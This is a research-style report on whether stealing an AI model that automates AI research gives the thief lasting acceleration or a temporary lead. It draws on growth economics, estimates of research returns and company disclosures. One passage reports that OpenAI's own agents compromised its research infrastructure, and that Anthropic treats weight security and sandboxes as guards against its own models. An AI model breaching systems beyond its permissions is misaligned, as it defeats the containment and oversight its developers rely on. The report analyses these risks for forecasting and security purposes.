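# Whether stealing an AI that automates AI research gives lasting acceleration or a one-off boost

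## What a thief takes and what AI can already do in AI research

AI companies now use their own models to do part of the research that leads to the next model. If a better model does that research better, each generation could bring the next one sooner, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. A trained model is also a file, so it can be stolen. This report is about whether a rival company, a state or a criminal group that steals a model capable of AI research would get the same feedback loop or only a head start that wears off.

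### Weights, training methods and compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, compares the model's output with a target, and adjusts the weights slightly. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them, along with suitable chips and software, can run the model without its maker's permission. The maker still has the original after a theft, so it may not notice that a copy was taken.

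A thief who steals only a model's weights can use the model but does not learn how to make the next one. Most of the training methods, meaning the code, data recipes and know-how the company used to produce the model, cannot be worked out from the weights.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, protects its model weights and its research secrets separately. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described new restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make the weights harder to steal. He also described a plan to move more research into similar environments to protect the company's "algorithmic secrets". A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had withheld most of the details of how AI speeds up its research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them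 would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, and acknowledged a commercial motive too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Compute, or computing capacity, is the ingredient that no thief can copy. AI companies use it to train models, to run experiments that show which changes to a model or its training are worth keeping, and to run finished models, which is called inference. An AI that does research uses inference compute, because every "AI researcher" is a copy of the model running on somebody's chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once models reach expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands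 that leading companies employ.

Those copies compete with training and experiments for the same chips, and a company can shift chips between research uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. Companies mostly don't publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues list this among the data that governments should ask for. A thief gets the file but not the chips, so it has to fit the copies, training and experiments into whatever compute it already has.

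### From assistant to researcher

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides this work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get compute, while engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. In the report, "automation" means any use of AI that accelerates this work, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process.

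Engineering was the first part of AI research to be automated. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, outlines the company's own history in stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents (models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents ran code and handed hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and does not date, models build and train their successors.

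The laboratories have borrowed a finer measure from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch split AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, it autonomously finds a problem, works out what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys a solution. This report uses "research-automating model" to mean one that can do much or all of the work of human AI researchers, which puts it around level 4 or 5 for most of these tasks.

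People also describe automation by how much it speeds up research. A 5x speed-up means that a laboratory makes five times as much progress as the same people with the same compute would make in the same time without AI. The figure is a rate and does not indicate how long the speed-up will last. If a 5x speed-up lasts six months and then stops, the laboratory makes two and a half years of progress in that time. It is then two years ahead of where it would have been, but it returns to its old pace. If the speed-up persists, the gain grows every month.

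The overall gain also depends on which tasks AI speeds up. Suppose that coding fills two thirds of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The other third takes as long as ever, so the researcher works about 2.4 times faster overall. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated the overall gain using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, he found that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output in every model he tried. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling. Even a correct figure for one researcher would not give the speedup for the whole company, because all its researchers wait for the same chips.

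### How far automation had gone by the end of 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed numbers. Its R&D Automation Index uses internal work records, such as Slack messages, and Epoch AI's scale to estimate the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

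None of this measures how much faster research goes. If a laboratory handed 26% of its work entirely to AI and the rest took as long as before, it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the remaining work would add to that speedup, but the index does not capture how much time that help saves.

Anthropic's public position on how much AI speeds up research changed within three months. Its August Risk Report said that AI had increased research speed considerably, but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above two times plausible. METR, which read the private version, judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed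 the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR also spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On a benchmark index the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI, mainly through assistance to human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR put AI's share at perhaps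 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of it and would by itself have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate.

These numbers are uncertain. The doubling could be overstated, METR says in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can also check little of the evidence. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated such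 answers as very weak evidence. The reported speed-up is 12x for a person but 2x for the company, so a speed-up figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures.

On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), says the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. By the end of 2026, then, Anthropic expected a sustained doubling without claiming to have observed one. The outside evaluator thought a doubling likely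 but could not show the public why.

In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents produced. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall speed-up, and warns that overall progress has probably increased less than the amount of code and the number of experiments. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

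Experts disagree about where the trend leads. At a July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues, participants tended to expect either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or an earlier plateau. The two camps start from different assumptions about how research works, so the organisers doubted that new data would settle the matter. Evidence since then has moved towards the faster view, but it shows only a doubling, with people still in charge.

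### What is public about theft

Companies have said much less about whether anyone has stolen such a model. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model from November to January to strengthen its security, he wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. He also wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number he considered representative of the industry. His explanation covers only one company's delay, so it does not rule out that a laboratory has lost a model, and a laboratory could lose a copy without noticing.

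OpenAI did disclose a breach by its own agents. In July 2026 it discovered that they had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training systems for a time. OpenAI does not describe this as a theft of weights, but the breach adds a company's own agents to the list of possible thieves. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) puts model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models, beside the sandboxes that confine them.

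### Two thieves

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. If a thief is a year behind a victim whose research is running at twice the ordinary pace, stealing the victim's best research model closes the gap in available models on the day of the theft.

Suppose this thief has few chips and cannot work out how to train a better model from the one it has stolen. It can run only a handful of AI researchers, so its own research barely speeds up. Each year the victim makes two years' worth of ordinary progress and the thief makes one. The theft puts the thief near the front for some months, but after twelve months it is again a full year's worth of ordinary progress behind, as it was before the theft.

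Another thief might steal the same file but have enough chips to run many copies and enough skill to turn their findings into a better model. That model would do research faster and help to make the next. The thief's pace of research might double in the first year and triple in the next, without any further theft. The thief may still trail a victim with more compute, but taking back the stolen file would no longer stop its research from accelerating. Whether any thief can reach this position depends first on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

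## The feedback loop in AI research and when it accelerates

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. A better model does more research, but if research gets harder just as quickly, the laboratory progresses no faster than before. Economists have studied for decades whether research effort keeps up with rising difficulty in other industries, and most published models of AI research use one of their equations. The equation applies equally to a laboratory that trained its model and to one that stole it.

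### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it to track algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute it takes to reach a given capability. One rough gauge is the compute it takes to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That amount fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Jones's law for A is:

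Improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort and δ is a constant that fixes the units. The parallel-work exponent, λ, determines how much research speeds up when more effort is applied in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would find twice as much in a year. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds research up by about half.

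The difficulty exponent, β, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

Growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a team of constant size keeps A growing at a constant percentage each year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises. For example, if β is 0.5, then once the team's algorithms are a hundred times as efficient, their efficiency grows at a tenth of the earlier rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI suggest the same pattern.

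The growth rate of A therefore stays steady only if effort keeps growing too. The gain from extra effort has to cancel the loss from extra difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort then equals λ/β, which is called r, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and effort has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep A tripling every year.

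### When AI does all the research

Suppose that AI takes over the whole of this work. The amount of AI labour then depends on the laboratory's compute, C, and on how efficiently its models use it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as labour = C × A and puts it into Jones's law in place of human effort. Dividing by A again gives:

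Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Now A appears on the right-hand side and has two effects. A higher A adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, and uses up easy improvements, which lowers it through β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises with A, even with no added chips. If they are equal, r is 1 and the growth rate is constant. If β is larger, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises.

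Ord uses r for 1+λ−β, the power to which A is raised before the division, rather than for λ/β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 while λ/β is 1.2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values otherwise generally differ.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, illustrates the difference with a toy laboratory. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and its chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. In the fading case, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers, which one, two and then four researchers write in 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling also takes 2 papers, but each later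 one takes only 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern never broke, infinitely many would fit into eight months. The fading case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

Growth that slows over time can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a laboratory whose first doubling after full automation takes a month, with r at 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After 300 days the software is about thirty times as good, and the slowdown becomes severe only after that. With r at 3, the first four doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and under 8 days.

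Compute enters this equation only through C^λ, which multiplies the pace of progress but does not affect r. If λ were 0.6, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips and the same A would progress at about a quarter of the pace. In this model, a thief short of chips gets a slower loop that still accelerates whenever the victim's would. This assumes that AI labour alone drives progress, which may not hold, because research also involves experiments and tasks that AI cannot do.

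### Acceleration without infinity

The eight-month limit in the toy laboratory comes from the equation. Under Jones's law with AI labour, A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r is above 1, which mathematicians call a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder claim that progress speeds up with no growth in people or compute.

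Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. He lets the speed of improvement be any function of A and adds up the time A takes to rise from its starting level to infinity. If the speed rises as A to the power 1.1, the total time is finite. If it rises as A multiplied by the logarithm of A, growth still overtakes every exponential, but the total time is infinite, so no singularity occurs. Under this second rule, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would reach 100, then 1,000, then 10,000.

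Ord thinks this form of growth is plausible if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as their number rises, for instance by picking up ideas from the others. He admits that a little extra difficulty or duplication would undo it. More generally, he argues that real laboratories improve their models in rounds, each of which takes time and adds a finite amount, so if rounds cannot become arbitrarily short, infinitely many cannot happen in a finite time. He concludes that a loop that accelerates normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

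It matters to a thief whether the growth rate keeps rising for a useful period, but not whether it would reach a singularity, because physical limits would stop growth long before then. Ord adds that considering only the efficiency of AI researchers understates the possible gains, since a laboratory could also make each one more intelligent.

### How researchers estimate r

No laboratory has handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the work. r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Eth and Davidson give a crude example. Across families of computer algorithms, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, which stand in for research effort, grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28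 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise treating with particular caution.

Epoch AI made more careful estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by its researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys the methods, and Eth and Davidson report the results for several fields. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Epoch compared the compute needed to train a system to a given standard with the number of researchers in the field. The most likely value of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. That range is consistent with either fading or accelerating growth, and it does not account for the possibility that the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort. For computer chess, Epoch's central estimate of r was 0.8.

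Eth and Davidson raise these figures for two reasons. Epoch measured only training efficiency, but techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from it. Better software also makes models more capable, in addition to making them cheaper. Each of these might double r, and they estimate a range of roughly 1 to 4 for recent conditions. Earlier work by Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though he thinks both may be too high.

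Eth and Davidson then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers in all these histories had more compute every year. If the extra compute made their discoveries possible, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would make fewer. They argue that this effect might be limited because more efficient software lets experiments run on less compute, AI researchers could waste fewer experiments, and some kinds of improvement need little compute. They call acceleration "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes, but say that one cannot be confident either way.

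Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjust r one step at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. A training method that is twice as efficient also yields a more capable model, which they judge to be worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers, so they double r to 2.8. Including improvements made after training raises r to about 4, and holding experimental compute constant lowers it to about 3.

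Their largest cut to r accounts for the easy improvements that researchers found at each new scale of hardware, which will stop appearing once the hardware stops growing. OpenAI had measured image-recognition efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months, against Epoch's 9. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 lowers r to 1.7. They also expect software to be closer to its limits by 2030, which lowers r by another 0.5. Their median r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%.

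| Field or source | r | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 |
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.8 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Epoch AI, reinforcement learning | 1.6 | How little training data a system needs |
| Epoch AI, logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | 1.1 | Algorithmic efficiency |
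| Eth and Davidson, compute growing | about 1 to 4 | Judgement, from the estimates above |
| Eth and Davidson, compute fixed | about 0.5 to 2 | The same, lowered for fixed hardware |
| Forethought, compute fixed | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Image-recognition figure with five adjustments |

The rows of this table are much less independent than they look. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch's image-recognition figure, and Davidson and Houlden start from it to reach their estimate of 1.2. That estimate also depends on judgements that could easily differ. Without the doubling for more capable models, it would be about 0.6.

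All of these estimates divide one rising trend by another. Since 2012 the number of researchers, the stock of chips and the efficiency of software have all grown exponentially, and the estimates attribute the whole gain in efficiency to researchers. If chips caused most of that gain, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve far less than r implies. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously because other researchers have found that algorithms for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a laboratory with enough training compute to exploit them. If that laboratory stopped adding compute, its capabilities would eventually stop rising, even if its algorithms kept improving.

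Better evidence would come from varying the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more people or more compute. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anson Ho of Epoch and Parker Whitfill of METR had called for experiments in a 2025 essay, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. No company has published such a trial.

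### From r to a forecast

Besides r, a laboratory's gain from full automation depends on how much its pace jumps on the first day and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate both. They imagine a system that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. In their model, half of software progress comes from thinking and half from experimental compute, which stays constant, and λ is 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers then makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15.

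In another team's survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress when asked for the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated the sources separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower estimate, with a median of eightfold and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by the time AI automates AI research.

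The limit on software is harder to estimate. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 computing operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would make training about ten thousand times as efficient. Better data and learning rules that a brain cannot use might add far more, and their estimate of the total improvement is between 10^6 and 10^16 times. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

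Combining the ranges, they find about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each software doubling until software reaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With their median λ, the pace of progress would rise by at most about a quarter over that period, then begin to fall. At the median values, nearly all the gain therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump. In a laboratory with r close to 1, automation mostly produces a higher speed that lasts a long time, with only slight further acceleration.

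A thief gets the initial jump only by running the AI researchers, so one that can run a tenth as many as the developer gets a smaller jump from the same model. Acceleration would eventually make up for that smaller start only if r were well above 1, in the upper part of the published range.

### When AI does only part of the research

At the end of 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work and did none of it fully autonomously, so the equation for full automation does not yet describe any known laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues extend Jones's law to partial automation using elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

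Suppose A rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. That extra effort raises the growth rate of A in proportion to λ, while greater difficulty lowers it in proportion to β. Growth accelerates if the gain is larger than the loss, which gives a condition with three factors:

Loop gain (ρ) = r × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to A

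Progress keeps accelerating on its own if ρ is above 1. In the simple model, under full automation, a 1% rise in A adds exactly 1% to research effort, because the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers. The last two factors then multiply to 1, so ρ equals r. While people still do much of the work, the same rise in A adds less to research effort, so ρ is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the stock of chips all roughly tripled each year in the period they rely on, so the growth rates cancel. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with more compute score higher, by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, the third factor is 6.5.

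There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, how research effort responds to capability. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

One estimate of what AI has delivered so far starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting, in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5, with r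 at 1, gives a loop gain of about 0.6, which is below the threshold.

Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Some users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a gain that large, but METR discounted such answers. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

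The assumption that r is 1 is as uncertain as the survey. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all the methods that go into a model. If research effort tripled each year in every case, the loop gain comes out as follows:

| Growth in A per year | r | ρ if AI made research 4 times as productive over the 16 points | ρ if it made research twice as productive |
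|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Only one corner of the table is above 1. It combines the fastest published estimate of progress with a survey result that the people using it distrust, but the calibration does not exclude that corner. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

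The 9% is also an average over sixteen months or more, while the loop depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that value to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If a point had been worth 2% in early 2025 and its value had climbed steadily to 15%, the average would still be close to 9%, but the loop would now be at the threshold. Nobody has published data that could distinguish this case from a constant 9%.

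The same factor can also be estimated from spending. A company that divides its research budget sensibly spends on running AI researchers in proportion to what they contribute. The response of research effort to capability is then that share of the budget multiplied by the importance of quality relative to quantity, which older data put between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. For the response to reach 15% per index point, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if the multiplier is 0.3, and all of it if the multiplier is 0.15. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth also counts as additional research effort, so unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, it suggests that the true r is now below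 1.

A loop gain above 1 could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two components, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, AI can cut the total by at most half. Progress would speed up while AI improved that component, then stall until it learned to improve the other. They expect such spurts mainly where a laboratory can easily check an improvement, as with making models run faster on existing chips.

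More capable models also earn more revenue, which can strengthen the loop by buying chips and data for the next round. In the full model, this can push the total past 1 when algorithms alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration because it works more slowly. A thief that has to hide its copy could hardly sell access to it, so it would gain less from this effect than the victim.

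### The case that the loop loses force

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI now improves AI but doubts that this will lead to a take-off. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction reduces the gain from each round of the loop. He expects progress in the next few years to be closer to linear than exponential.

He first objects that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error by running thousands of small experiments, but building a leading model requires making many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last one to three per cent of performance, which is easy to do on one test by making the model worse at everything else. He compares the current hype to that around automated machine learning during his doctorate, which never changed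 his job. In the three-factor condition, his objection means that research effort responds weakly to capability.

His doubts about parallel agents concern λ. Directing three or four agents helps a researcher a great deal, and directing thirty or forty can still help, but few people could think of useful work for three or four hundred every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Historical estimates of r include the duplication among human researchers, who differ in training and taste. If copies of one model duplicate each other more, their λ is lower than the human one, and every estimate of r based on human research is too high for AI. Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 is not adjusted for this.

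Lambert also points out that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. This slows the loop in any large organisation, but it is his weakest objection in the case of theft. Lambert says the friction isn't substantial, and a state that stole a model might be more willing than a commercial laboratory to let automated researchers allocate its compute.

Lambert's essay describes a period of rapid improvement followed by saturation, so it is consistent with METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. The disagreement is about whether AI can learn the parts of research that are hard to check. Lambert thinks the best researchers' intuition will remain the bottleneck for years. Cunningham and colleagues cite modest evidence against this. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos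 Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, choosing the better of two next steps is a much smaller job than setting a research programme.

If Lambert is right, a stolen model helps most when the thief already has excellent researchers and least when the thief hopes to use it in place of such researchers.

### Several laboratories in one loop

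All the models so far describe one laboratory. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the analysis to several, using a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. The quantity is χa/σ, where a is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if χa/σ is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

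In Jones's law, σ is β, and χa is λ multiplied by the response of research effort to A, so the reproduction number equals the loop gain. Burtsev derived the threshold independently of Cunningham and colleagues but from similar assumptions, so the agreement confirms the algebra and adds no evidence that the assumptions hold. His version does show separately a loss that the others include in a single number. If AI researchers produce twice as many good ideas but the staff can check only half of them, χ falls and the loop gain does not change.

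He also separates speed from amplification more sharply. More compute or staff can make a laboratory fast while its reproduction number stays below 1, and a laboratory can pass 1 while it still looks slow. Just above the threshold, gains compound so gradually that they resemble ordinary progress. An outsider watching benchmark scores therefore could not tell whether a thief had started an accelerating loop, at least in the early cycles. When research is very fast, the length of a development cycle limits how quickly gains can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.5, for example, a gain can grow by at most half per cycle, however much compute the laboratory has. The number can also drop back below 1 as research gets harder.

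Improvements also pass between laboratories through publications, hiring and shared tools. If two laboratories each had a loop gain of 0.6 and worked alone, their improvements would get smaller over time. If every improvement in one also raised research in the other with a strength of 0.5, the pair would have a loop gain of 1.1, and progress in both would accelerate.

If the first laboratory steals from the second and gives nothing back, the combined loop gain in Burtsev's model is the larger of the two separate ones, here 0.6. Repeated theft would raise the thief's level each time but would not start an acceleration that neither laboratory had before. If the victim's own gain were above 1, the thief's capabilities would accelerate along with the victim's for as long as the thefts continued. After a single theft, whether the thief's capabilities accelerate depends on its own loop gain.

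## When a stolen head start fades, lasts or grows

A laboratory that steals methods or a model would have kept improving without them, so its gain is the difference between where it stands after the theft and where it would have stood on the same date without it. If it steals a training method in January that its own staff would have found in December, it is eleven months ahead of where it would have been on that method, but the advantage may be gone by the end of the year. The gain is not measured against the victim's progress, so a thief can gain a great deal and still trail its victim.

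Economists have long asked a similar question about countries. A country that starts to save more or removes a trade barrier becomes richer than it otherwise would have been. It may grow faster permanently, or it may only reach a higher level of income and then grow at its old rate.

### Level effects and growth effects

Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, distinguishes growth effects, which change the rate at which an economy grows along its steady path, from level effects, which move the whole path up or down without changing its slope. He takes the distinction from Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which output depends on labour, capital and a technology that improves at a given rate. If a country in that model permanently saves more, it builds more machines, but each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Solow (1987) explained in his Nobel lecture,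 *Growth Theory and After*, that such a country ends up with more output than it would have had and "must therefore grow faster for a while". Its permanent growth rate still depends only on technology.

While output is still adjusting, a level effect can look like a growth effect. Lucas imagines removing an inefficiency that lowers a country's output by 5%, a loss he considers enormous. Spread over ten years, the gain adds half a percentage point to annual growth, and nothing afterwards. With values that fit the American economy between 1909 and 1957, his version of the model takes about eleven years to return halfway to its steady path. Someone who saw only the first five years of faster growth could not tell when it would end.

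Solow took technological progress as given. Around 1990, Paul Romer and other economists began to model it as the product of research. Jones (1998) reviews these models in *Growth*. In the simplest, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate for as long as they keep working. Research effort therefore has a growth effect. If AI research worked this way, a stolen model that doubled a thief's research effort would double its pace of progress for as long as the extra effort lasted.

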